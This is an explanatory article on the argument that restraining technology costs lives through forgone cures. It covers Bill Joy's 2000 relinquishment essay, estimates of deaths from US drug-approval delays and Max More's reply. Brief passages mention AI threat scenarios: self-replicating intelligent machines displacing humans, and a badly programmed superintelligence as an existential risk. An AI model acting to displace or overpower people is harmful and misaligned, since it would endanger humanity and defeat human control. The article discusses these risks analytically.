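# Forgone cures and deaths from delay as an argument against restraining technology

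## Bill Joy's proposal of 2000 and the meaning of a death from delay

The argument from forgone cures is an objection to restraining technology. When a society delays or gives up a life-saving technology, some people die who would otherwise have lived. According to the argument, these deaths count against restraint even though nobody can identify who died because of it. Disputes over drug approval made the reasoning familiar. Since 2000 people have also applied it to nanotechnology, genetic engineering and AI, where the stakes are larger. Critics of these technologies fear human extinction, and supporters hope for an end to most disease and perhaps to ageing.

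### Joy's essay

Much of the later debate goes back to an essay by Bill Joy that *Wired* magazine published in April 2000. Joy was a cofounder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and had earlier written the text editor vi and worked on the Berkeley version of Unix, so he was not an obvious enemy of technology. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) called the essay a landmark and criticized sensationalists (or perhaps Sun's business rivals) for seizing on a single extract, a quotation from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber.

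Joy's main thesis in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) was that genetics, nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) and robotics differ from earlier dangerous technologies because their products can copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a self-replicating machine or organism can turn one mistake or malicious act into many. Joy's example from genetics was an engineered plague. His example from nanotechnology was "gray goo", the engineer Eric Drexler's scenario in which tiny replicators out-compete natural life and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. His example from robotics was a species of intelligent machines that could build improved copies of themselves and displace humans. He thought the computing power for such machines might exist by 2030.

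Joy saw two further differences between the new technologies and the weapons of the twentieth century. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to need large facilities. The new technologies would require little beyond knowledge, so an individual or a small group could misuse them. Also, companies were developing the new technologies for profit, whereas governments had developed the old weapons in their own laboratories, and the profit motive gave nobody much reason to publicize the dangers.

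Joy cited two estimates of how likely the worst outcome was. The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", and the philosopher John Leslie put the risk of extinction at "at least 30 percent". Joy gave no period for Leslie's number, but Leslie's book *The End of the World* gives humanity a chance of "perhaps as high as 70 per cent" of avoiding extinction for the next five centuries, as quoted by the engineer Ronald Bracewell in his review *Apocalypse sooner or later* (Times Higher Education, 1996). So "at least 30 percent" is a fair reading of Leslie only if "within five hundred years" is added. If the danger were the same every year, which Leslie did not claim, 30 percent over five centuries would come to about 0.07 percent a year, or 3.5 percent over fifty years. Leslie thought gray goo was probably two or three centuries away, whereas Joy expected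 the enabling breakthrough within about twenty years.

The number is also less certain than it looks. Leslie (1996), in *The end is nigh*, described starting from a "guesstimate" of 5 percent for extinction within five centuries and raising it to 40 percent because of the doomsday argument, which is based on our place in the order of human births. If humanity were to last for millions of years and fill the galaxy, people alive today would be improbably early in that order, whereas their place would be ordinary if humanity ended soon. According to the argument, we should therefore think an early end more likely than we otherwise would. This reasoning remains controversial, and an eightfold increase is a large adjustment to base on it. Bracewell had a different objection, that Leslie had surveyed the separate risks in detail but then simply reported a feeling about the total instead of combining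 them by standard actuarial methods.

Joy considered two ways of living with the danger and rejected both. Spreading into space would leave most people behind, and the problems might follow the colonists. Defensive "shields", such as a nanotechnological immune system for the biosphere, might attack what they were meant to protect, as an immune system does in autoimmune disease. Joy proposed relinquishment instead, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. Joy's model was the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons, followed by the international conventions on biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993.

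Joy admitted that enforcement would be hard. Inspectors would have to tell forbidden work from legitimate work in commercial laboratories and in cyberspace, on an unprecedented scale, and people would resist the loss of privacy and trade secrets. Scientists would need a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath, and the courage to report violations. Joy did not list the technologies to give up. He thought golden rice, a crop engineered to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing if its developers took proper care, so he was not proposing to give up all genetic engineering. Without a list, it is difficult to estimate what the proposal would forgo, because a ban on self-replicating machines would prevent quite different cures from a ban on altering human genes.

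Joy acknowledged that genetic engineering might soon treat or even cure most diseases, that nanomedicine might treat more, and that together the new technologies could "significantly extend our average life span". But he argued that nobody should pursue near immortality without weighing the added risk of extinction, and that humanity might do better to choose a different utopia, built on altruism. The essay does not estimate how many people would die because the cures were delayed or never developed.

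### The Extropians

The people readiest to notice that gap were the Extropians, a transhumanist movement that wanted to use technology to overcome human biological limits. According to Nick Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Max More and Tom Morrow launched the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992, and the institute's mailing list gave many people their first contact with transhumanist ideas. The movement was clearly libertarian at first, though More later stepped back from that position. Its members regarded ageing as a problem to solve. More (1998), in *The Extropian Principles*, challenged "the inevitability of aging and death" and sought an indefinite lifespan through means that included genetic engineering and molecular nanotechnology. More opposed coercive central control there, but also favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful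 technologies". In 1999 More read *A Letter to Mother Nature* at a conference in Berkeley. The first of its seven "amendments to the human constitution" promised an end to "the tyranny of aging and death" through genetic alterations, synthetic organs and any other necessary means. More did not think this would happen by itself, and in a message to the list that December scolded enthusiasts for long life who were doing nothing to improve their own chances of reaching it. For someone who held these views, relinquishment threatened research that might save their life, and More soon published a reply to Joy.

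### Counting deaths from delay

A death from delay is a death that would not have happened, or would have happened later, had a technology arrived sooner. The definition is counterfactual: it compares the actual course of events with one in which the technology came earlier, and nobody can observe the second. Any count of such deaths is therefore an estimate, and a simple version of it is

D = N × f × p × t

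Here N is the number of people who die each year from the causes the technology addresses, f is the share of those deaths it would prevent, p is the chance that it works at all, and t is the number of years of delay that restraint adds.

Suppose a disease kills 200,000 people a year. A proposed treatment has an even chance of working, and would prevent 40 percent of those deaths if it did, but a new rule would delay it by three years. Then D = 200,000 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 3 = 120,000 deaths. This figure is an average of two possible outcomes, since the delay would cause 240,000 deaths if the treatment works and none if it fails.

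N and f often have some data behind them. With a technology that does not exist yet, p and t are mostly judgement, and the answer moves in proportion to each. Keeping the same disease and the same 40 percent:

| Chance that the treatment works (p) | 1 year of delay | 3 years of delay | 6 years of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 8,000 | 24,000 | 48,000 |
| 50 percent | 40,000 | 120,000 | 240,000 |
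| 90 percent | 72,000 | 216,000 | 432,000 |

The largest figure is 54 times the smallest, although nobody has changed a single fact about the disease.

The easiest quantity to overstate is t, because it covers only the delay that restraint causes. Suppose the manufacturer in the example would have needed two of the three years anyway to build a factory. Then the rule adds one year, and D falls from 120,000 to 40,000. D is also lower when restraint is only partly effective. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, argued that it is probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. If so, relinquishment would add few years and cause few deaths from delay, but it would not add much safety either. A critic who calls a ban unenforceable cannot also blame it for the deaths that a fully effective ban would cause. If a ban is permanent and effective,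 t has no natural end, and D grows for as long as one keeps counting, or until somebody finds another cure.

Multiplying averages can also give the wrong toll. Suppose two situations are equally likely. In one, the evidence for the treatment is strong (p is 90 percent) and the regulator holds it for one year. In the other, the evidence is weak (p is 10 percent) and the regulator holds it for five. The average p is 50 percent and the average t is three years, which gives 120,000 deaths again. The correct method is to multiply p by t within each situation and then average the results, which gives 56,000. Multiplying the averages exaggerates the toll whenever the least promising technologies are restrained the most, which is roughly what careful regulators aim for.

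Slow uptake doesn't change the eventual total loss from a delay, so long as N stays constant and nothing better arrives in the meantime. If a treatment takes ten years to reach everyone, a three-year delay pushes the whole process back by three years, and the loss eventually adds up to what it would have been if everyone had received the treatment at once.

The formula also counts deaths but ignores the years of life lost. Those years depend on the mortality hazard, a person's chance of dying per year. If the hazard stays constant, remaining life expectancy is one divided by the hazard, which gives five years at 20 percent and fifty years at 2 percent. A treatment that rescues someone from one disease leaves all the other hazards in place, so for a frail patient of ninety it may add only a little time. The hazard actually rises steeply with age, and the Extropians wanted to stop that rise.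 Someone whose hazard stayed at 0.1 percent a year could expect to live another thousand years, and on that assumption each death from delay means far more lost years than it does in ordinary medicine.

### Who the victims are

Drug regulation shows most plainly why deaths from delay get little attention. A regulator can wrongly approve a harmful drug or wrongly delay a beneficial one. If an approved drug poisons fifty patients, those victims are visible because they can be identified. If a good heart drug arrives two years late, people die in the meantime, and their deaths are attributed to heart attacks. A statistician may be able to estimate how many of them the drug would have saved, but not which ones, since some would have died even with it. Regulators are blamed mainly for the visible victims rather than these invisible ones, so they have a reason to err towards delay. A common measure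 of the problem is the drug lag, which is how much later a drug reaches patients in one country than in another, or than it could have.

But if restraint prevents a catastrophe, nobody can name the people it saves either, and they never learn that they were in danger.

Joy's case adds a difficulty that drug regulators do not face, because restraint is meant to reduce an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. One such risk, according to Bostrom, is a badly programmed superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. How an existential risk compares with D depends on whose interests count.

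On the person-affecting view, an act is good or bad because of how it affects particular people, in this debate mainly those alive now. Extinction is then as bad as the deaths of everyone living, about six billion people when Joy wrote. If the three-year delay that caused 120,000 deaths in the invented example also lowered the chance of a disaster that killed everybody by one in 50,000, it would prevent as many expected deaths as it caused. So even on this view, the deaths from delaying a treatment for a single disease outweigh only a small extinction risk. The case for speed becomes strong only when N and f are enormous, as they would be for a technology that ended ageing.

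The impersonal view also counts people who might come to exist. If extinction would prevent ten times as many future lives as there are people alive, and each counts as much as a present life, the balance point drops to about one in 550,000. It drops further if the future would be longer. Some philosophers refuse to count merely possible people because, they argue, such people can have no right to be born. Leslie called this bad philosophy and said it would be another threat to human survival if anyone listened to it.

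However, the impersonal view does not favour every kind of restraint. Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers the permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction, so he classed a permanent halt to technological development as an existential disaster. A pause of some years loses the people who die during it, but giving up a technology permanently may also lose much of the future that the restraint was meant to protect. Joy wrote of knowledge "best forgone" but did not say for how long.

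## Drug approval in the United States and the people who died waiting

In an 1850 essay, the French economist Frédéric Bastiat described a shopkeeper whose son breaks a window. People see the glazier earn a fee but not what the shopkeeper would otherwise have bought. Bastiat thought a good economist counts a policy's unseen effects as well as the seen ones. Starting in the 1970s, critics of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applied this rule to medicines, and the Extropians later borrowed their argument.

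### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

A German company introduced the sedative thalidomide in 1957. It went on sale in more than 40 countries, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. When an American company applied to sell it in 1960, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey withheld approval while she looked into reports of nerve damage. In 1961 doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, put the worldwide toll at about 10,000 babies and estimated that US approval would have added another 10,000 to 19,000.

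Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962. A 1938 law already required manufacturers to prove that a new drug was safe. The amendments also required them to prove that it worked, and gave the FDA control over human trials. Applications that had previously succeeded automatically unless the agency refused them now needed its approval.

The lawyer Sam Kazman, in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution* (1990), found this ironic, because the problem with thalidomide was safety, and the old law had kept it out. But the old law may not deserve much credit. Kelsey was looking for nerve damage, and according to Gieringer, 13 of 22 later animal experiments failed to reveal the birth defects. American children escaped largely because children in other countries had been exposed first.

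### Peltzman's forecast

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published the first serious comparison of the law's costs and benefits, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. The economists Daniel Klein and Alexander Tabarrok describe his method in *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020). Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962 to build a statistical model of how many new drugs appeared each year. The most important variable was the size of the prescription market two years earlier, because companies spent more on research when the market was large, and drugs took about two years to develop at the time. The model fitted the period before the law well. Peltzman then used it to estimate what would have happened if Congress had never passed the amendments, and it predicted 41 new drugs a year, compared with an actual average of 16.

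Congress had passed the law to stop useless drugs, and losing 25 drugs a year would do no harm if all 25 were useless. So Peltzman checked whether the drugs on sale had improved. According to Mulligan's summary in *Peltzman Revisited* (2021), drugs that the American Medical Association rated ineffective took a somewhat larger share of sales after the law than before it, and new drugs held on to their sales no better once the FDA was certifying that they worked. Peltzman concluded that the law's net effect on consumers was like a 5 to 10 percent tax on their drug purchases.

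This estimate measures money lost and does not count deaths. Gieringer agreed with Peltzman's conclusion but saw weaknesses in the method. The fall in new drugs began some months before the amendments took effect, and other countries had a similar fall. Thalidomide may also have made American companies more cautious even without the amendments. Peltzman had a partial answer. New drugs in the United States fell by 54 percent relative to those in Britain, so a worldwide cause cannot explain the whole decline. Gieringer's other objection, which is harder to answer, was that Peltzman inferred the value of drugs from what people paid for them, and people have paid a great deal for worthless patent medicines.

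The study became influential anyway. *Reason* magazine reported it to libertarian readers, citing Milton Friedman's January 1973 *Newsweek* column, and the White House's *Economic Report of the President* drew on it in 1975. But Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), described the response of drug policy specialists to such attempts at weighing risks and benefits as "exceedingly chilly".

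### The two errors

Peltzman's figures gave critics a cost, but they did not explain why the FDA would go on imposing it. For that the critics turned to the uneven blame for wrongful approval and wrongful delay. Klein and Tabarrok, in *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs*, set the possibilities out roughly like this:

| | The drug is beneficial | The drug is harmful |
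|---|---|---|
| **The FDA allows it** | Correct decision | Wrongful approval. People can identify the victims, and the error tends to correct itself. |
| **The FDA holds it back** | Wrongful delay. Nobody can identify the victims, and the error can last for years. | Correct decision |

Apart from blame, a wrongful delay is harder to correct than a wrongful approval. A bad drug leads to complaints, lawsuits and medical review, which eventually remove it, but no particular event prompts anyone to end a wrongful delay.

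Critics often quote a 1974 remark by Alexander Schmidt, then FDA commissioner. Schmidt said he could not find one case in the agency's history in which a congressional committee had investigated a failure to approve a drug, while hearings that criticized approvals were too frequent to count. In *Rx* (1979), the pharmacologist Wardell gave an example from 1974. The FDA approved the heart drug propranolol for angina based on thirteen published studies, which Wardell considered at least six years late. A House subcommittee then accused the agency of breaking the law, after a consultant told the subcommittee that all thirteen studies were defective.

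Henry Miller, a physician who worked at the FDA from 1979 to 1994, described the same pressure from inside the agency. Miller's team was ready to recommend approving genetically engineered insulin after four months, at a time when the average review took more than two and a half years. Miller's supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but refused to sign because the quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

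But the FDA sometimes faced pressure to approve drugs faster. In 1979 Congress held hearings on the drug lag, and the FDA set up a faster track for important drugs. Wardell also mentioned that in 1970 the agency released L-Dopa, a treatment for Parkinson's disease, before the usual final stage of trials. Congressmen with the disease had urged the agency to release it.

Most victims of a drug lag are invisible and do not know that a treatment is waiting. AIDS patients were the great exception. They knew their diagnosis, followed the research through activist organizations, and in some cases smuggled drugs in from abroad. In October 1988 they demonstrated at the FDA's headquarters, which Kazman called the first time the agency's victims had confronted it as a group. The agency widened access to experimental drugs and let individuals import limited amounts of unapproved ones. It had already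 approved AZT, the first AIDS drug, in 107 days. Kazman attributed the change to gay political power and thought less organized groups of patients would have got much less. Nobody could say which patients an earlier drug would have saved, but the activists made a group of living people at risk visible, and that was enough to change the agency's policy.

### Beta blockers and the figure of 100,000

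The United States did fall behind Britain in introducing new drugs. Among drugs that both countries introduced between 1962 and 1965, the United States was on average six months ahead, but between 1966 and 1971 Britain was ahead by fifteen months. Cardiovascular drugs were especially affected, and Wardell wrote that the FDA approved no new drug for high blood pressure from 1963 to 1973. The best-known count of deaths from such a lag concerns beta blockers, which slow the heart and reduce its workload.

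Propranolol, the first beta blocker in the United States, went on sale in 1968, three years after Britain had approved it. The FDA then held back others because of signs that some of them might cause tumours. Commissioner Donald Kennedy defended this in 1978, arguing that a great many patients would take these drugs for years, so long-term animal tests should come first. Wardell replied that one of the drugs, practolol, could be saving 10,000 American lives a year among people who had already had a heart attack, though in *Rx* he added the condition that doctors used it "optimally". His point seems right for heart attack survivors, since a possible cancer in later life matters less to someone who may soon die of a second heart attack. It is weaker for the much larger number of people with mildly raised blood pressure.

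In November 1981 the FDA approved another beta blocker, timolol, for preventing second heart attacks. How many people had died waiting depends on the annual figure and on when the clock starts:

| Who made the estimate | Lives saved a year | Length of delay | Deaths from delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gieringer, from publication of the main timolol trial | 6,500 to 10,000 | 7 months | 4,000 to 5,800 |
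| Wardell, from Sweden's approval of a similar drug, alprenolol | 10,000 | 3 years by 1979 | 30,000 (implied) |
| Gieringer, from the first clinical evidence in 1974 | 6,500 to 10,000 | 7 years | 45,000 to 70,000 |
| Kazman | up to 17,000 | about 6 years (implied) | up to 100,000 |

Kazman's total comes from the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Drug Approvals and Deadly Delays* (about 2010). It starts from an FDA statement that the drug approved in 1981 might save up to 17,000 lives a year, well above the 6,500 to 10,000 that Gieringer also attributed to the agency. The total is older than Kazman's article. Gieringer cites a *Wall Street Journal* editorial of 2 November 1981 titled "100,000 Killed", to which the FDA commissioner replied in a letter two weeks later. In 1990, Kazman had described a ten-year delay from 1967 to 1976, but the later article dates it from the mid-1970s to 1981,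 so the two periods hardly overlap.

Kazman wrote that as many as 100,000 people "may have died" waiting, a figure that is the product of two upper estimates. Walter Williams repeated it in a 2011 newspaper column, *A killer agency*, with "might have died". The Daily Signal later dropped the "might" and wrote that as many as 100,000 people "died", which made the estimate read like a count. The same article placed them in the "invisible graveyard", a phrase for people who would have lived if regulators had not held back a cure.

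Gieringer notes in a footnote that propranolol was already on the market and that American doctors may legally prescribe an approved drug for a purpose the FDA has not approved. Both facts affect every row of the table. Heart patients could still get a beta blocker during the delay, but none was labeled for this use, and doctors were reluctant to go beyond the label. The total should therefore exclude patients who received propranolol anyway and those whose doctors would not have prescribed the new drug.

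The starting date matters even more. Counting a seven-year delay is right only if a sensible regulator would have been convinced in 1974. In hindsight, the chance that the drugs worked (p in the formula for deaths from delay) is 100 percent, but the FDA did not know that at the time. Counting only seven months is too short, because earlier trials already pointed the same way and Sweden had acted on them. A total in the tens of thousands is plausible, but 100,000 requires the most favourable assumption at every step.

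### Practolol's record in Britain

Practolol is an awkward example for a critic of delay, because Britain had allowed it and then taken it off general sale before Wardell wrote. Its manufacturer, Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), began selling it as Eraldin in June 1970. According to a debate in Hansard (1976), the record of the British Parliament, more than 250,000 people took it for at least a year. In June 1974 a letter in the *British Medical Journal* linked it to inflamed eyes and skin rashes. ICI warned doctors that July, and the official safety committee followed in January 1975.

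In March 1975, *Untoward effects associated with practolol administration* (Wright, 1975) described 27 patients with damaged eyes, three of whom had lost much of their sight. Other patients developed a rare peritonitis that blocked the intestine. In July 1975 ICI and the committee withdrew practolol from ordinary pharmacies. Hospitals could still use it, but only for short-term treatment of disordered heart rhythms when the alternatives did not work, according to a ministerial answer (Hansard, 1976). Preventing second heart attacks means taking a drug for months or years, so by 1978 Wardell was recommending practolol for a kind of use that Britain had ended three years earlier.

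By 30 November 1977 the safety committee had received about 1,620 reports of suspected reactions, including 25 deaths, though the drug was not necessarily the cause in every case (Hansard, 1978). With 250,000 users, that is about one report for every 150 people and one reported death for every 10,000. The true numbers were probably higher. After a newspaper article in Birmingham, the local member of Parliament quickly found six more cases in one constituency, and an action group found 60 in the region. The United States had nearly four times Britain's population, so a similar history there might have produced some 6,000 reports and 100 deaths.

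100 deaths is a small number compared with 10,000 lives a year, and Wardell knew about the side effects when he called them controllable. The main trial of practolol found fewer deaths among patients who took it, but almost all of the benefit was in those whose heart attack had damaged the front wall of the heart, so fewer people stood to gain. Wardell's annual figure held up better than his choice of drug, since the FDA's own estimate for timolol reached 10,000 at the top of its range.

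Practolol also does not show that American testing worked. Gieringer points out that nobody ever submitted it to the FDA, so the agency neither caught its dangers nor delayed an application for it. A long-term animal study under way when the reactions came to light found nothing, even when researchers examined the animals' eyes and skin. Alfred Morris, the minister who answered the 1976 debate, said that finding such reactions before sale would take trials on many thousands of patients, and that the delay would deny people a valuable drug. He wanted better monitoring after sale instead.

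### Totals for other drugs

Kazman proposed that the FDA publish a similar calculation whenever it approved an important drug. Misoprostol prevents the stomach ulcers that aspirin and related painkillers can cause. Assuming 10,000 to 20,000 ulcer deaths a year and a drug that was 94 percent effective, Kazman estimated that its nine-and-a-half-month review led to 8,000 to 15,000 deaths. For streptokinase, which dissolves clots after a heart attack, Kazman started with 700,000 hospital patients a year, of whom 9 percent died. Cutting those deaths by 18 percent would save about 11,000 patients a year, or 22,000 over a two-year review.

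Both estimates compare the actual review with no review, as though the FDA could have approved each drug on the day the application arrived. The misoprostol estimate also treats a 94 percent reduction in ulcers as a 94 percent reduction in deaths, and assumes that every patient at risk would eventually take the drug. The proposal has a more basic flaw, because an audit of approved drugs leaves out the drugs that failed. The FDA spent time reviewing those as well, and the audit would not count the lives saved by keeping them off the market.

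Some treatments were delayed rather than lost. Kazman estimated that a delay of more than three years in approving interleukin-2, a treatment for advanced kidney cancer, might have contributed to over 3,000 deaths. In trials, 15 to 20 percent of patients had remissions of six months or longer, and the drug killed about 5 percent.

Gieringer tried to estimate the total deaths caused by delays in drug approval. With help from experts, he estimated that new drugs had reduced deaths from stroke, high blood pressure, pneumonia and other diseases by 50 to 102 per 100,000 people between 1950 and 1977, an average improvement of 1.9 to 3.8 per 100,000 each year. If every drug had arrived a year later, the death rate in any given year would have been higher by that amount. In a population of about 200 million, this is 37,000 to 76,000 extra deaths per decade. Gieringer adjusted the figures for reviews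 lasting 8 to 19 months, excluded tuberculosis from the low estimate, and arrived at 21,000 to 120,000 deaths per decade.

To estimate how many people the delay protected, he listed the world's large drug accidents from 1950 to 1980 and asked how many more Americans would have suffered if the United States had been as lax as other developed countries. He estimated about 5,000 more casualties per decade, or 10,000 at worst. Delay therefore appeared to have harmed at least twice as many people as it protected, and perhaps far more.

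Gieringer acknowledged that the experts' answers were partly guesswork and that most of the fall in deaths came from drugs the FDA had approved before 1962, when its delays were short. His result is therefore an estimate of how many people delay would kill if later drugs were as good as those of the 1950s, not a count of actual deaths. Klein and Tabarrok nevertheless report that Gieringer put the loss at "hundreds of thousands". His range works out to about 48,000 to 276,000 deaths from 1962 to 1985, so only the upper part of the range supports their description.

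### Faster review after 1992

A 1992 law allowed the FDA to charge drug companies fees in exchange for meeting review deadlines. Reviews did speed up, which provided a better test than any forecast. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that earlier access to drugs was worth as many as 310,000 life-years. They also estimated that the drugs companies submitted under the new system and later withdrew for safety reasons caused the loss of at most about 56,000 life-years, which was less than even their lowest estimate of the gain. But they calculated the gain by converting economic value into years of life, so Gieringer's doubt about judging health by what people pay applies here too. The figure for harm also leaves out drugs that did damage and stayed on the market.

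The record of drug withdrawals gives the critics some support. Klein and Tabarrok cite a comparison from the years of the drug lag, in which about 3 percent of approved drugs were withdrawn for safety reasons in the United States and Spain, and 4 percent in Britain. They add that the American rate did not rise when reviews sped up in the 1990s, although the number of withdrawals did. Still, a drug can do serious harm before it is withdrawn. The diabetes drug troglitazone, which the FDA approved in January 1997, was linked to about 63 deaths from liver damage before it left the market in March 2000.

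The best evidence that faster review reduces safety comes from studies of later safety problems and label changes. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues, in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), found that drugs approved just before a review deadline had more safety problems later than drugs approved at other times, although FDA staff disputed the data. The Harvard researcher Aaron Kesselheim found that drugs on faster timelines were more likely to need changes to the safety information on their labels. The advocacy group Free the People concedes this in *FDA Approval Process for New Drugs is a Death Sentence for Americans*, but notes that Kesselheim thought the extra risk reasonable for a promising drug against a life-threatening disease. A label change may mean that a drug harmed people, or only that doctors learned more about it, so these findings show that faster review reduces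 safety but not how many people died as a result.

Mulligan looked for cases where the FDA could hardly be protecting anyone from a useless product. Generic drugs are one such case, because doctors have already used the same compound for years under its brand name. Yet in 2015 the median application for a generic took 42 months. The agency approved 1,286 generics in the two years to April 2017 and 1,754 in the next two, after Congress renewed the fee system and a new commissioner gave priority to competition. Drug prices had been rising by 3.7 percent relative to other prices, but then fell by 1.5 percent. In Mulligan's model, easier entry for generics discourages some innovation, but cheaper drugs more than make up for it. Enrolment in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, also fell in those years, which may explain part of the change in prices.

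Mulligan's second case, the COVID-19 vaccines of 2020, bears more directly on deaths. He found that accelerated approval had "unprecedented net benefits" because the vaccines improved health and changed the course of the whole economy. He also noticed that some people who cannot get an approved treatment take remedies outside the FDA's jurisdiction, which nobody has to prove safe or effective. A delay can therefore cause the kind of harm that the regulator is trying to prevent, and most counts leave this harm out.

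The pandemic also brought the invisible graveyard to a wider public. In December 2020 Tabarrok posted daily reminders of how many Americans had died of COVID-19 since Pfizer applied for authorization. He quotes one, with a count of 14,696, in Marginal Revolution's *The Invisible Graveyard is Invisible No More*. He called this "simple math", but most of those people had caught the virus too early for any vaccine to help them, since the FDA took three weeks to authorize the vaccine and a first dose needs about two weeks to protect anyone. The deaths from delay came afterwards, among people who received their doses up to three weeks later than they could have. Their number depends on how many doses were ready and how fast the virus was spreading that winter, and it could be smaller or larger than 14,696.

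### The case for strict approval

Every estimate of deaths from delay depends on knowing that the drug works. Researchers know that beta blockers save heart patients because trials compared the drugs with a placebo. Without a legal requirement to prove effectiveness, companies would have less reason to pay for such trials and patients would have less reason to join them.

Wrongful approval can also have victims nobody notices. The victims are visible when a drug causes a strange new injury, as thalidomide did. But when a patient on a heart drug dies of a heart attack, nobody suspects the drug, even if it is useless or slightly raises the risk of a heart attack. In 1989 the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that encainide and flecainide, which doctors were giving to heart attack survivors to steady the heartbeat, more than doubled the death rate. Doctors had prescribed them in good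 faith, and patients' families could not have discovered the harm, because only a controlled trial could separate the deaths the drugs caused from those that would have happened anyway.

Much of the prescribing of encainide and flecainide was "off-label", for purposes the FDA had never assessed, and it killed heart patients. This counts against one of Klein and Tabarrok's main arguments. They point out that off-label prescribing often works well, as when doctors learned to treat stomach ulcers with the antibiotic amoxicillin, and they conclude that Congress should drop the requirement to prove effectiveness altogether.

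Practolol also supports the case for caution. Abraham and Davis (2006), in *Testing times*, treat it as Britain's first drug disaster after thalidomide and blame a culture of "reluctant regulation" that put too much trust in drugs and their makers. They compare Britain unfavourably with the United States. A country that waits can also learn from those that do not, as the United States did with thalidomide, but not every country can wait, because a new drug has to be used somewhere first.

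A defender of the FDA can add that the usual comparisons involve different kinds of harm. Gieringer weighed lives lost to delay against "casualties" of bad drugs, most of whom survive. Klein and Tabarrok conclude that his comparison understates the case against the FDA. Yet a baby born with severely deformed limbs lives with the injury for decades, while many of the people a heart drug would have saved were old and had other illnesses. The gap between the harm from delay and the harm from bad drugs would be narrower if measured in years of healthy life instead of the number of people harmed.

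This defence justifies the testing, but it does much less to justify the time an application spends waiting after the tests are finished. Wardell, for all his anger, thought the requirement to prove effectiveness "reasonable" in itself. He proposed that reviewers start reading results as the trials produced them, which he thought would save at least two years per drug without changing the data the FDA required. The insulin that Miller's supervisor would not sign for was held up after its testing was done. The beta blockers were a mixed case, because the FDA was waiting for animal studies that might have found something, but was also asking for American trials to repeat what foreign ones had shown.

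Kazman and Gieringer wanted to go further and end the FDA's power to ban drugs. The agency would still judge them, but patients could buy unapproved ones with a clear warning. Gieringer noted that British doctors were already giving thalidomide to women with a rare disease, who signed a statement that they knew the danger and did not intend to become pregnant. This worked because thalidomide's effects were well known by then. With a new drug, patients would learn from the warning only that the risks are unknown, and a company that can already sell the drug has less reason to pay for studies of those risks.

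## Max More's reply to Bill Joy

In the spring of 2000, Max More made a complaint related to that of the FDA's critics, but about technologies that mostly did not exist yet rather than existing medicines. In *Luddites are everywhere!*, posted to the Extropian mailing list on 14 March, More (2000) said he had not yet read Joy's essay but offered to pass members' criticisms on to Joy through a private *Wired* e-mail list. His own reply, the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), appeared on 7 May.

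More first complained that Joy had not read the existing work on the subject. The Extropians had been writing about these technologies for twelve years, and the Foresight Institute, which Eric Drexler had founded, had been planning for the dangers of nanotechnology. More then argued that relinquishment was unworkable and "ethically appalling". Eleven days later he announced the essay to the media in a press release, *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy* (2000). In it he quoted a sentence from the essay in which he accused people who hold back the technologies of "complicity in the face of entropy and death". He toned the sentence down a little for the press release, replacing a warning about power passing to "the destroyers" with one about "dangerous hands".

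### Why More thought relinquishment could not work

Joy had hoped that humanity could agree to hold back. More replied that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that offered them huge medical benefits and military advantages. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. They had less chance of stopping every company, army and hidden group from doing work that fits in a small laboratory. More considered such an agreement a utopian fantasy and argued that forcing everyone to comply would create a dystopia.

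Max More thought partial relinquishment would be worse than none, because responsible people would give up the technology and leave it to those "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". He therefore argued that open societies should develop it faster and put more work into defences. He accepted some narrower precautions, such as Drexler's idea of nanomachines that stop working without some uncommon ingredient. He also wanted people to absorb each advance in AI as quickly as they could, partly by connecting computers directly to the body, so that AI never became a rival species.

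The nuclear example is weaker than More suggested. By 2000, more than half a century after the first bomb, about eight countries had nuclear weapons, so controls had slowed the spread considerably without stopping it. A ban that slowed nanotechnology as much would postpone cures by decades, but it might not give Joy the safety he wanted, because he feared that a single accident or malicious release could cause a catastrophe.

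More also declined to discuss genetic engineering because he considered its dangers insignificant compared with those of nanotechnology and runaway AI. This left out the engineered plague Joy had warned about. More also did not address the possibility of keeping genetic engineering and relinquishing only the other two technologies. Genetic medicine was the closest of the three to treating patients, so if it was safe, many of the patients he worried about would still have got their cures.

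### The moral argument

More compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager. Pascal held that reason cannot settle whether God exists, but that belief is the better bet. A believer gives up little and may gain an eternity in heaven, while a nonbeliever gains little and risks eternal damnation. Joy's case for relinquishment has the same form if we would lose little by giving up the technologies and would greatly lower the risk of extinction. According to More, Joy "loads the dice" on both points.

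More's comparison of Joy's argument to Pascal's wager is partly fair, because Joy acknowledged the likely cures but never weighed them. However, the wager depends on an infinite prize, which outweighs any finite cost even if the prize is very unlikely. The deaths of six billion people would be a finite loss, and the 30 percent chance that Joy quoted is not remote. With finite stakes, either side could outweigh the other, so More's objection requires a calculation, which he did not attempt.

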